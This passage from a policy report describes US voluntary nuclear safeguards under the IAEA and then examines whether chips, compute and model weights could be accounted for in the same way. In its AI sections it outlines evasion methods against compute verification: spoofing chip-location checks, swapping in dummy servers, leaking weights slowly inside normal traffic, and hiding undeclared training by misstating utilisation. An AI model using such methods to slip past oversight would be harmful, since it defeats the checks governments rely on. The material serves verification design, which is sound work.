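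The NRC also controls who enters the plant. If someone arrives claiming to be from the IAEA and the NRC hasn't confirmed the visit, the company must telephone the NRC within an hour and keep the person out until the NRC confirms it. An NRC employee accompanies the inspectors throughout.

The NRC enforces the rules on companies, but according to its page on international safeguards, it is also responsible for representing its licensees' concerns about secrets and plant operations, both within the government and abroad. This dual role is tolerable at a plant where the IAEA makes its own measurements, but at a plant that only reports, the IAEA depends much more heavily on the NRC and the company.

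### Documents that stay in the country

A company can ask the NRC not to send the IAEA particularly sensitive information that the company normally keeps confidential. It must identify the document, or the part of it, and give full reasons. The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate, and has to consider that the IAEA must also protect commercial secrets. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place in the United States where IAEA staff can read the document.

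A company that wants information withheld from the IAEA as well as the public must specifically request both. It can also propose a special material balance area around a secret process step, as INFCIRC/153 allows. Classified information never goes into the design questionnaire.

Companies seem to rarely need these protections. The NRC's 2025 paperwork estimate, *Draft Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations*, projects no new requests in a typical year. It allows 12 hours a year at each of four firms for design information that the agency has agreed to keep available in this way.

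### The US Additional Protocol and search warrants

The United States signed an Additional Protocol in June 1998, but it came into force only in January 2009. The State Department did not recommend sending it to the Senate until April 2002, in the letter that opens *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). The Senate consented in March 2004, and in 2006 Congress passed the law to carry it out.

The reports the protocol requires largely follow the general model, but companies have to describe their buildings only on the sites of plants that the IAEA has selected, according to the NRC (2008) rule that applied the protocol to licensees. About 30 NRC licensees file roughly 180 reports under the protocol. The Commerce Department handles commercial activities that the NRC doesn't regulate.

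The government can refuse any access that it alone decides would expose activities of direct national security significance, or places and information connected with them. Where it lets inspectors in, it can use managed access, and in exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. Inspectors need the government's authorisation to take environmental samples.

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, also limits inspections of private property. Under the 2006 law, officials first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses, they apply to a judge for an administrative warrant, which doesn't require evidence of a crime. For inspections at two hours' notice, the law allows entry without consent or a warrant as far as the Constitution permits. NRC licensees already have to admit inspectors under Part 75, so warrants matter most for companies without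 a nuclear licence, such as a firm that makes centrifuge parts.

A secret enrichment plant in the United States would not breach the NPT, so the Additional Protocol's usual purpose of finding undeclared activities largely does not apply there. The export reports are more useful because the IAEA can compare them with what the importing country declares.

### Which plants the IAEA has chosen

White-Horton and Lane, writing in about 2017, count between 700 and 1,000 inspections under the agreement since 1981. Most took place at sites that held material from the American weapons programme.

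| Period | Plants | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | Six power stations, six fuel plants, one store, one centrifuge plant | 209 |
| From 1994 | Hanford, Rocky Flats, Y-12, Lynchburg and Savannah River, which held surplus weapons material | over 600 |
| 2014–2015 | Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico | 2 |

*Figures from White-Horton and Lane.*

In the 1980s the IAEA largely followed the idea behind the offer. About every two years it selected a different commercial fuel factory and two power reactors, and released the previous ones. By the end of 1984 it had selected every commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, either for inspection or for reporting, so no fuel company could complain that its rivals had escaped selection.

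The centrifuge plant, at Portsmouth in Ohio, belonged to the Department of Energy. Gordon and colleagues had studied inspection methods for it in 1981. From August 1983 to July 1985, inspectors had limited unannounced access to the cascade halls, the approach that the Hexapartite Safeguards Project had just recommended. The department cancelled the centrifuge project in June 1985, and the plant came off the list in July, once staff had removed the nuclear material.

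The emphasis changed after September 1993, when President Bill Clinton announced that the United States would put surplus weapons material under safeguards. One of the sites, in Lynchburg, Virginia, belonged to a private company, BWXT, which diluted 50 tonnes of highly enriched uranium there and finished in June 2006. The inspections showed other countries that material from dismantled warheads was not returning to the arsenal, a purpose that had little to do with competition between fuel companies.

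By 2020, IAEA inspectors were visiting only a plutonium vault at the Department of Energy's Savannah River Site. Four private plants reported to the IAEA but were not inspected. The NRC's question-and-answer page, *IAEA Safeguards*, lists them as Framatome's fuel factory in Washington state, Westinghouse's in South Carolina, Global Nuclear Fuel's in North Carolina, and Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico. The NRC also said that inspectors had visited 12 of its licensees' plants since 1980, though another of its pages gives 13, and that the IAEA had selected none of its licensees for inspection since 2010.

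That last statement seems to conflict with the two visits to Urenco, which White-Horton and Lane call inspections. But the Reporting Protocol also lets the IAEA send staff to check a plant's design information. The visits were probably for that purpose, so both accounts can be right.

The NRC's 2025 statement shows little change. The IAEA had selected four of 256 eligible licensees, and the NRC expected it to select one more within three years. The statement doesn't name the fifth licensee or indicate whether the IAEA would inspect it.

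### What it costs the companies

The NRC estimates that American companies spend 3,234 hours a year on paperwork for Part 75. The four selected firms do nearly all of it, each spending 780 hours on accounting and control, which is well under half of a full-time job. At $317 an hour, the total cost is $1,025,178, including about $247,000 for each selected firm's accounting work. NRC staff spend another 518 hours reviewing the information.

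The dollar figure is rough. It uses the hourly rate the NRC charges for its own staff, and companies' clerks probably cost less, but it also leaves out several standard accounting forms that the government counts elsewhere. The total was $931,392 in 2022 for the same number of hours, so the increase comes only from the NRC's higher rate.

These figures cover reporting without inspections. An inspected plant would also have to escort inspectors, halt work for stocktaking and make room for cameras. A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of 4 per cent fuel a year may be inspected for up to 740 person-days, so a competitor abroad can face a much heavier burden than any of the four American firms.

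### Puerto Rico and the other Caribbean territories

Since 1989 the United States has had a binding duty to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful activities in Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands, the Guantanamo Bay naval station and a few small islands. This duty comes from a protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. The protocol covers territories in the region that outside countries control, and the United States is a party to it, as the IAEA's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency* states.

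The agreement for the US territories has no list of facilities for the IAEA to choose from, and it covers even small holdings. A firm in Puerto Rico that uses depleted uranium as radiation shielding may have to report it every year, while the two Turkey Point power reactors in Florida, which contain far more dangerous material, need not send the IAEA any accounts unless it selects them. The holdings in the territories are small enough for a small quantities protocol. About six licensees report under the territories agreement, and each spends roughly eight hours a year on its records.

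### The other four offers

Britain, France, Russia and China also have voluntary offer agreements. Britain's resembles the American one and covers its civil plants, except those the government excludes for national security. The other three governments choose what to offer for safeguards. Hiroshima for Peace, a website run by Hiroshima prefecture, lists the facilities where the IAEA reported safeguards in 2019.

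| State | Offer in force since | Facilities in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1978, with a new agreement after it left Euratom | An enrichment plant and two stores |
| United States | 1980 | A store |
| France | 1981 | A fuel plant, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant |
| Russia | 1985, as the Soviet Union | A store |
| China | 1989 | A power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant |

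The United States made the first offer and has by far the longest published list, but it had fewer types of plant under inspection than China. This comparison is weak evidence of how open each state is, because the IAEA chooses where to inspect. The IAEA doesn't publish the number of inspections in these five states, but ONR counted 31 in Britain in 2025, so the IAEA still makes regular use of some offers.

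### Private reactors without an NRC licence

In 2025 the Department of Energy began authorising private reactors and fuel plants itself, so that companies could build them without first getting an NRC licence. By 30 September it had conditionally chosen five companies for its fuel programme, including Oklo and Valar Atomics (Nuclear News, the American Nuclear Society's magazine, 2025). A successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, covers both reactors and fuel plants. In August 2026 it added 13 projects by 12 companies (Nuclear News, 2026). These included enrichment, the technology that most concerns safeguards specialists.

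INFCIRC/288 applies to all facilities in the United States without direct national security significance, whoever authorises them. The Department of Energy's *List of Facilities Eligible for Safeguards* likewise defines eligibility without mentioning licences. In 2017 the list included 29 of the department's own sites, one of which is the only American facility under inspection.

Part 75, however, may not bind companies that have only the department's authorisation. It applies to anyone who holds or has applied for an NRC licence, permit or certificate, to licensees of states that have taken over some of the NRC's work, and to anyone whose nuclear material the NRC regulates. The NRC would also not receive the licence application that normally leads it to nominate a plant.

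The Department of Energy can close the gap by nominating the plants and writing the safeguards duties into its agreements with the companies. It already has safeguards rules for its own sites and contractors. Companies that seek a commercial licence, a process the fuel programme is meant to speed up, will come under Part 75 when they apply. Until one of these happens, the United States could promise the IAEA access to a plant with no obvious rule requiring the owner to grant it.

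This would matter in practice only if the IAEA selected such a plant. It might do so, because several of these companies are building new types of reactor, and Australia wanted inspections to include plants of advanced design. Inspecting a new design would also give inspectors experience with it before the company sold it abroad. Under a comprehensive agreement, the change of regulator would not put coverage in doubt, because the state has to account for all the material whichever agency regulates the plant.

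### Symbol or substance

Critics can fairly call the offer symbolic. The United States writes the list of eligible facilities, decides what counts as national security and can withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA does not regularly inspect any private American plant. For the five nuclear-weapon states, it concludes each year only that material under safeguards at the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or was withdrawn as the agreements allow.

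According to the NRC, the offer's purpose is to show other countries that safeguards won't put their plants at an economic disadvantage. It was not designed as a check on American weapons and is close to worthless as one. The offer served its purpose reasonably well in the 1980s, when inspectors moved from one American fuel factory to the next. Johnson's promise of equal treatment has since become weaker in practice. Westinghouse's Swedish factory now has to accept inspectors from both Euratom and the IAEA, while its factory in South Carolina only sends reports. The same difference exists between Urenco's plants in Germany and New Mexico.

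Few people seem to mind, perhaps because the same companies often own plants in the United States and abroad. Foreign groups own Westinghouse and Urenco, and the French utility EDF controls Framatome. An owner with factories in both places has less reason to complain that inspections favour the American one. Safeguards have also become a normal cost of the industry since 1967. Governments might object more to a similar offer for AI, because the leading firms are mostly American.

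Training inspectors is a sound reason to inspect American plants, but it applied mostly in the past. Inspectors practised unannounced visits to cascade halls at the Portsmouth plant soon after the six countries had agreed on them, and the first visits in 1962 had a similar purpose. Inspectors can also train at plants in non-nuclear-weapon states, where their findings help verify a treaty obligation. The best American plants for training are new kinds that exist nowhere else.

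The trade data are the strongest argument for the offer as it works now. Three of the four reporting plants make reactor fuel and the fourth enriches uranium, so they handle much of what the country exports to power companies abroad. The NRC says that their reports help the IAEA know more about transfers into other countries. If an American plant reports a shipment that the receiving state never declares, the IAEA has a specific discrepancy to ask about. Reporting takes each of the four firms a few hundred hours a year, and the IAEA can get the data without inspectors in the United States.

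## Whether AI chips and models can be accounted for like nuclear material

American fuel companies can report their uranium to the IAEA in a few hundred hours a year because uranium can be weighed and located, and a shipment that leaves one ledger should appear in another. An AI company has chips, the processing time they supply, and the model weights produced by training. Chips can be accounted for much like reactor fuel. Processing time is harder to measure, and the method barely works for model weights.

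| | Fuel assemblies | AI chips | Chip use | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes | Yes, by serial number | Roughly, in chip-hours | No, because anyone with the file can copy it |
| Can they locate it? | Yes | Yes, best when the chip is online | At the data centre that supplies it | Only the copies the company knows about |
| Can they seal it? | Yes | Yes, inside a server or store | No, only the meters that record it | Partly, by encryption |
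| Would they notice a loss? | At the next count | At the next count, or when the chip stops replying | Only if it is large | Usually not |

### Counting chips by serial number

An AI chip is a separate item that keeps its identity, so nobody has to weigh or sample it. If every chip were on a register, the expected material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero, as it is for fuel assemblies at a power reactor. Each advanced chip also contains a unique cryptographic key that it can use when switched on to sign messages. These signatures are much harder to fake than a serial number on a sticker.

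Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, keep a central registry of chips and their owners. It would record each sale, move or scrapping, much as a fuel plant reports inventory changes. BIS's current licences and export filings show how many chips companies have shipped over time, but not how many are at a site now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but foreign data centres that it has approved in advance to receive chips must keep such logs and report twice a year.

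A registry also needs an initial inventory. A comprehensive safeguards agreement begins with the state's initial report on all its nuclear material, but nobody has a similar list of the world's chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but located only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. The 4.5 million chips without a named owner include 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China.

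Epoch worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government that could demand sales records would do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the specialised memory that goes with them. The accounts could therefore begin at a few factories.

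### The data centre as a balance area

A data centre would make a good material balance area. Chips arrive at a loading dock, go into servers, and leave when they fail or the owner sells them. Staff can keep a book inventory of serial numbers and compare it with what is in the racks and the spares store.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 IAEA tools and looks for an AI counterpart to each. The counterpart to the physical inventory listing, the itemised list that follows a stocktaking, is a hardware inventory report. A developer or data centre operator would list its AI chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems, and send the list confidentially to a central body. The other items would help in checking the declared number of AI chips. For example, a site that declared 5,000 chips but had cooling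 for 20,000 would need to explain the difference.

Krawec rates this tool low in feasibility because it needs a central body that can make companies report, and none exists. That is a fair assessment of an international scheme, but nuclear reports go through a national authority first, and BIS already collects inventory reports from some data centres. A single government with the legal power could therefore require hardware inventories before any international body existed.

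Inspectors would have to check these lists against real machines. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already in China. An inspector who only read the stickers would have found nothing missing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then switching on some machines and having their chips sign a message.

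They also suggest a check that doesn't require a visit, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. They argue that this would be a small burden on companies because data centres already replace failed chips. In one American fleet of 1,056 chips, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year.

That is true only if BIS is looking for large losses. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and replaces 45 a year. If a tenth of the chips had been smuggled away, 29 requests would give a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one of them. If only 1 per cent had been smuggled, BIS would need about 300 requests, nearly seven times the number the company replaces in a year. The IAEA has the same problem with false drums of uranium, but its inspectors can test a drum without sending it away.

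Seals would reduce the number of checks, because an inspector could verify a server once and close it with a seal that shows tampering. At the same replacement rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to open about nine servers a week, and probably more because other parts fail too. That is manageable if staff log each opening and inspectors check a sample.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, classes on-site inspection as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors could also check a data centre's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

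### Smuggling and location checks in late 2026

AI chips are small, valuable and easy to resell, so some are not where the accounts list them. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2 per cent of Epoch's world total, but enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, has called the diversion found by officials and journalists "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Both claims can be true, because officials and journalists have probably found only some of the smuggled chips.

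Servers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. A registry based only on shipping documents would still have listed them in Malaysia.

Location checks could show such a move. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. Shanghai is about 3,700 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 37 milliseconds.

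The delay sets only an upper limit on distance, because a slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a poor connection. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could send the signal on a longer route to obscure where a chip is, or use private high-speed cables to make it appear somewhere else. Private cables work best against a checker who assumes ordinary internet speeds, so landmark servers should be close together and the time limits strict. Someone could also take over a landmark server.

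The method works only on chips that are installed and online, so it can't follow chips in transit or in a warehouse. A registry would help, since BIS would know which chips should have started responding. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. This is very little compared with the chipmakers' profits.

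The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to know where exported chips are. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. That month the American semiconductor industry's trade association, whose members include Nvidia, objected that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could meet the requirements, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not confirm his account.

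The Act had not become law by the end of November. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual defence bill. The Act would provide for locating chips but not for disabling them. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027, which would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

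Nvidia acted before Congress did, announcing on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. It covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a per cent of Epoch's world total.

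Fleet Intelligence does not send data directly to Nvidia and can't by itself identify smuggled chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Like a nuclear plant operator's ledger, it helps an honest company prove what it holds, but it would reveal little about a buyer who never installed it.

Weaknesses in these accounts are already contributing to export restrictions. On 17 November the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could let governments replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules. Companies that lose sales to such bans therefore have a commercial reason to want better accounts.

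### Data centres that nobody has declared

A registry can be correct and still leave out a hidden data centre, as Iraq's accounts left out its weapons programme. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre must be to escape outside notice. Satellites can generally detect sites with the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draw around 10 megawatts, because their cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. In a test the two cite, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

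The table combines their findings with the time each site would take to do 10²⁵ operations. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more operations than that. The last column uses 10²⁴ operations, the lowest limit on training in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

| Chips | Power | What outsiders might see | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
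|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | A site that is difficult to conceal | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or very large chillers | 33 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 11 months | 33 days |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9 years | 11 months |

*Times are arithmetic, assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 35 per cent effective use. Small sites may be less efficient.*

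A site at the limit of what satellites reliably detect could therefore reach the EU's threshold in about a month. The smuggled chips in Tavenner's estimate would fill 45 such sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten stress that the 10,000-chip limit rests on a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the search is harder when an owner hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't then be ruled out with confidence. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines have steady demand much like a data centre's. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts.

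Inspectors would also have no equivalent of the IAEA's environmental sampling, because chips leave no particles that reveal where they have been. Inspectors who found an empty hall could tell at most that someone had installed large power and cooling systems there.

### Accounting for what the chips do

Knowing where the chips are doesn't show how they are being used. A data centre in Malaysia could account for every chip and still rent them all to a Chinese firm that American rules bar from buying any. The Standard reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power abroad in this way.

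Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, have the most detailed plan for checking chip use. Their working paper, which had not been through formal peer review, sets out six "layers" of verification, each meant to detect large violations without the others:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
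- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The inspected party can be a private institution or a government. As part of an agreement, a government could bind the companies on its territory and so stand in for them, as states do under nuclear safeguards.

The plan adapts the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. Inspectors would check that a company's declared work took place as described and followed the rules. They would also look for unknown data centres. In known ones, they would look for undeclared work through "compute accounting", which means estimating how much computing the chips could have done and checking that declared work explains nearly all of it.

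Baker and colleagues chose compute because the other inputs to AI are harder to account for. Electricity and water have too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no physical space. Their scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. This spares small users, but the scheme would not cover a dangerous use that needs only a few chips.

Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. In a 30-day month, they provide 72 million chip-hours. Chips never reach their full speed on real work, so the inspectors assume that they average 35 per cent of it. Each chip-hour then yields 1.26 × 10¹⁸ useful operations. If the company declares training runs and other work totalling 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, that work accounts for about 68 million of the 72 million chip-hours.

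| Line in the account | Chip-hours (million) | Useful operations |
|---|---|---|
| Available in the month | 72.0 | 9.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Explained by declared work | 68.4 | 8.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Unexplained | 3.6 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |

*A worked example, using one of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe.*

The unexplained line corresponds to MUF in a nuclear account. Here it is 5 per cent of the total, which would be enough for nearly half of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. If the same gap appeared every month, the company could pass the threshold in a little over two months. The gap may have innocent causes, such as idle chips, crashed jobs and small tests that nobody recorded, much as powder collecting in glove boxes can add to a fuel plant's MUF.

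As with plutonium, the same percentage error is more serious at a larger scale. A company with a million chips and a 5 per cent gap in its accounts would leave 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained every month, more than four times the EU threshold.

The figure of 35 per cent is the weakest part of the calculation. Baker and colleagues report that effective use ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. If the company in the example secretly reached 45 per cent, its declared work would take only 53.2 million chip-hours. The gap would appear to be 3.6 million chip-hours but would actually be 18.8 million, enough for 3 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations.

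If the inspectors protected themselves by assuming 45 per cent, but an honest company's chips really ran at 35 per cent, 18.8 million of the company's hours, a quarter of the total, would seem unexplained. The IAEA faces the same choice between false alarms and missed losses when it sets a threshold for MUF.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could reduce the error by basing their assumption on similar jobs elsewhere, helping companies to meet it, and checking whether the pattern of power use fits the declared work. The estimate would still not be exact. The speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, which alone would amount to around a million chip-hours in the example.

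Inspectors also need to check that the company did the work it declared. They could pick random segments of a training run, repeat them on chips they trust and compare the results. The company would have to keep its data and the intermediate versions of the model, and make its calculations reproducible, which takes some care because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next. Inspectors would need further tests to detect forged records of a run that never happened.

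Unlike plutonium, chip-hours can't be stored. The plutonium at Tokai was still in the glove boxes when the IAEA asked the operator to recover it. Last month's chip-hours no longer exist, so inspectors depend on meters and logs that were secure when the chips were running. But a thief can't carry chip-hours away, and anyone misusing a declared data centre has to use machines the inspectors know about.

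Very little of this is ready for use. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around both the chip-based and the sensor-based layers. Keeping the margin of error small might require one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of sensors. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start much sooner, but Baker and colleagues don't know how reliable they would be.

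A simpler arrangement would be to monitor the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of every chip inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, proposes this. This arrangement resembles the special material balance area that the IAEA allows around a secret process step. The paper explicitly leaves the problem of undeclared hardware to other work.

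### Why the balance fails for model weights

Calculating material unaccounted for can detect a theft only if the theft reduces the inventory, and copying a model file does not. A company that begins the month with one trained model, receives none, sends none out and ends the month with one has zero material unaccounted for, even if a thief copied the file during the month.

Accounting for a model by counting its copies would not show whether one had been stolen. A company that sells access to a model loads the weights onto many servers at once and makes or deletes copies as demand changes. It could log all of these copies, but the log would not include one on a thief's computer.

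A company might catch the theft of a model's weights while the data is leaving, but a slow transfer might look like ordinary traffic. The weights of a large model can take up about a terabyte. If a data centre normally sends its customers 10 terabytes a day, a thief could take a one-terabyte file in ten days by adding 1 per cent to that traffic. A strict cap on outgoing data would be more effective, but a room that may release only a few kilobytes can't serve millions of customers.

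Encryption is the closest equivalent to a seal. Baker and colleagues mention that chips could keep weights encrypted so that only other approved chips could read them. A stolen file would then be useless without one of those chips. But the security features of today's chips have at best a mixed record, and lone researchers with small budgets have broken the protections on leading companies' chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology.

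Inspectors could identify a model by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the whole file. This helps confirm that the model a company sold is the one it tested, but it is nearly useless for finding stolen copies, because changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint.

Some companies also publish their weights. After that, anyone can download, alter and pass on the file, and neither the company nor its government can recall it. The rule that ends safeguards on unrecoverable nuclear material could never apply to a published model. Even a company that has never published its weights can't prove that it has deleted every copy.

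The IAEA can keep using 8 kg of plutonium as its significant quantity because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. AI has no equivalent fixed quantity, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute. Newer chips also fit the same compute into a smaller building.

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ operations today and a tenth of that after some years of progress. A site now needs 10,000 chips to do this in a month. Later it would need only 1,000, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold falls, finding hidden sites is likely to be the first part of any agreement to fail. They expect tracking of new chips and monitoring of known sites to last longer, because inspectors would already know those chips existed.

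Baker and colleagues accept that nobody could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Accounting for chips and models could serve this purpose for as long as the most advanced models need very large data centres.

### The objection that AI is intangible

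*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, argues that AI has no equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, an essential input that suppliers can withhold. Chips come closest, but Horowitz and Kahn say that smugglers already get them into China and that the lead of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States is temporary. They add that technical knowledge spreads without limit and that trained models are software that companies want to sell widely. They also point out that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

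Belfield (2024) had made the opposite case nine months earlier in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He counts 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each specialised good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Frontier training also needs huge, expensive and visible infrastructure, so he thinks regulators could focus on five to ten of the largest companies.

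Both can be right, because Belfield describes the market as it was in 2024 and AI Frontiers predicts what will happen to it. Koopmanschap and Barten side with Belfield for the next few years. They think nobody could now build a frontier chip factory in secret, because it would be too large and complex. Smuggling is also consistent with Belfield's description. It shows that officials lose track of chips after the sale, an accounting failure that a registry is supposed to correct.

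The disagreement matters less for accounting than for export controls. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, and a cartel needs a scarce input. Safeguards accounting doesn't need one. Many countries mine uranium, and the IAEA can still verify Japan's stocks because Japan reports them. If China made frontier chips in large numbers, American export controls would lose much of their force, but an agreement that included China could still count those chips at the Chinese factories. Without China, the accounts would miss those chips, and the gap would grow as China built more factories.

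The objection is much stronger for weights and algorithms. Belfield assumes that ever more compute will keep driving progress, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. The lack of a natural dividing line is also a problem. Negotiators can agree on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but a model trained with slightly less compute would be nearly as capable.

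### What companies can still declare

A government that can't count weights can still ask what a company did to produce and protect them. Belfield lists four kinds of report that American policy had begun to require by 2024: plans for very large training runs, measures to protect weights from theft, large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the executive order behind these reports in January 2025, but the list is still sensible.

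Inspectors could check some of these declarations much more thoroughly than others. A training run is the easiest to check, because it should match the chip-hours at a known data centre and inspectors can rerun parts of it. They can repeat a safety test if the company gives them the same model, and the fingerprint would show whether it had. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran confidential safety tests in a pilot, using some existing chip security features. The aim is for the company to keep its weights private and the testers to keep their questions private, with only the result leaving the machine.

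Security measures are harder to verify. Inspectors can check locks, access logs and staff rules, but a clean inspection gives little assurance about an employee who has a grudge months later. These measures also matter more than they do at a nuclear plant. After uranium went missing at Apollo, American regulators could point to both physical security and the accounts. Accounts would not reveal a theft of model weights, so protecting them would depend almost entirely on security. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

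Companies will not want to send training code or detailed security plans to an international body. Inspectors could instead read them at the company's offices, as IAEA inspectors do with sensitive plant designs. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. An engineer who worked on an undeclared training run would notice that it was missing from the declaration sooner than an inspector would.

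Some reporting can start without a treaty. Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary declarations, modelled on a scheme in which states tell the IAEA more than they are required to. Developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec would add incident reports, summaries of compute use and detailed results of attempts to make a model misbehave. Companies choose what goes into such reports, so the reports are weak evidence on their own.

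She rates one tool high, a public database of open information about AI, such as research papers, company announcements, patents and shipping records. It would copy a system that IAEA analysts use to look for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any company or government. It would help inspectors most with chips and data centres, since new buildings and large shipments, unlike copied files, usually leave a public trace.

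## Whether governments could answer abroad for private AI companies

Inspectors can count AI chips and check training runs only if someone makes the companies cooperate. Under nuclear safeguards, the government makes private plants cooperate. It knows which firms hold uranium and plutonium, can compel them to keep records and admit inspectors, and can take away their licences. A government that made promises to other countries about its AI companies would need similar powers over them.

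General international law requires much less, and it doesn't normally treat a private firm's conduct as an act of the state. The nearest duty comes from the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate another state's rights. A government that doesn't know what a company's software is doing is unlikely to breach that duty.

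### Powers over AI developers in December 2026

No government has the hold over AI developers that it has over nuclear operators, though the EU and China come fairly close.

| | European Union | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
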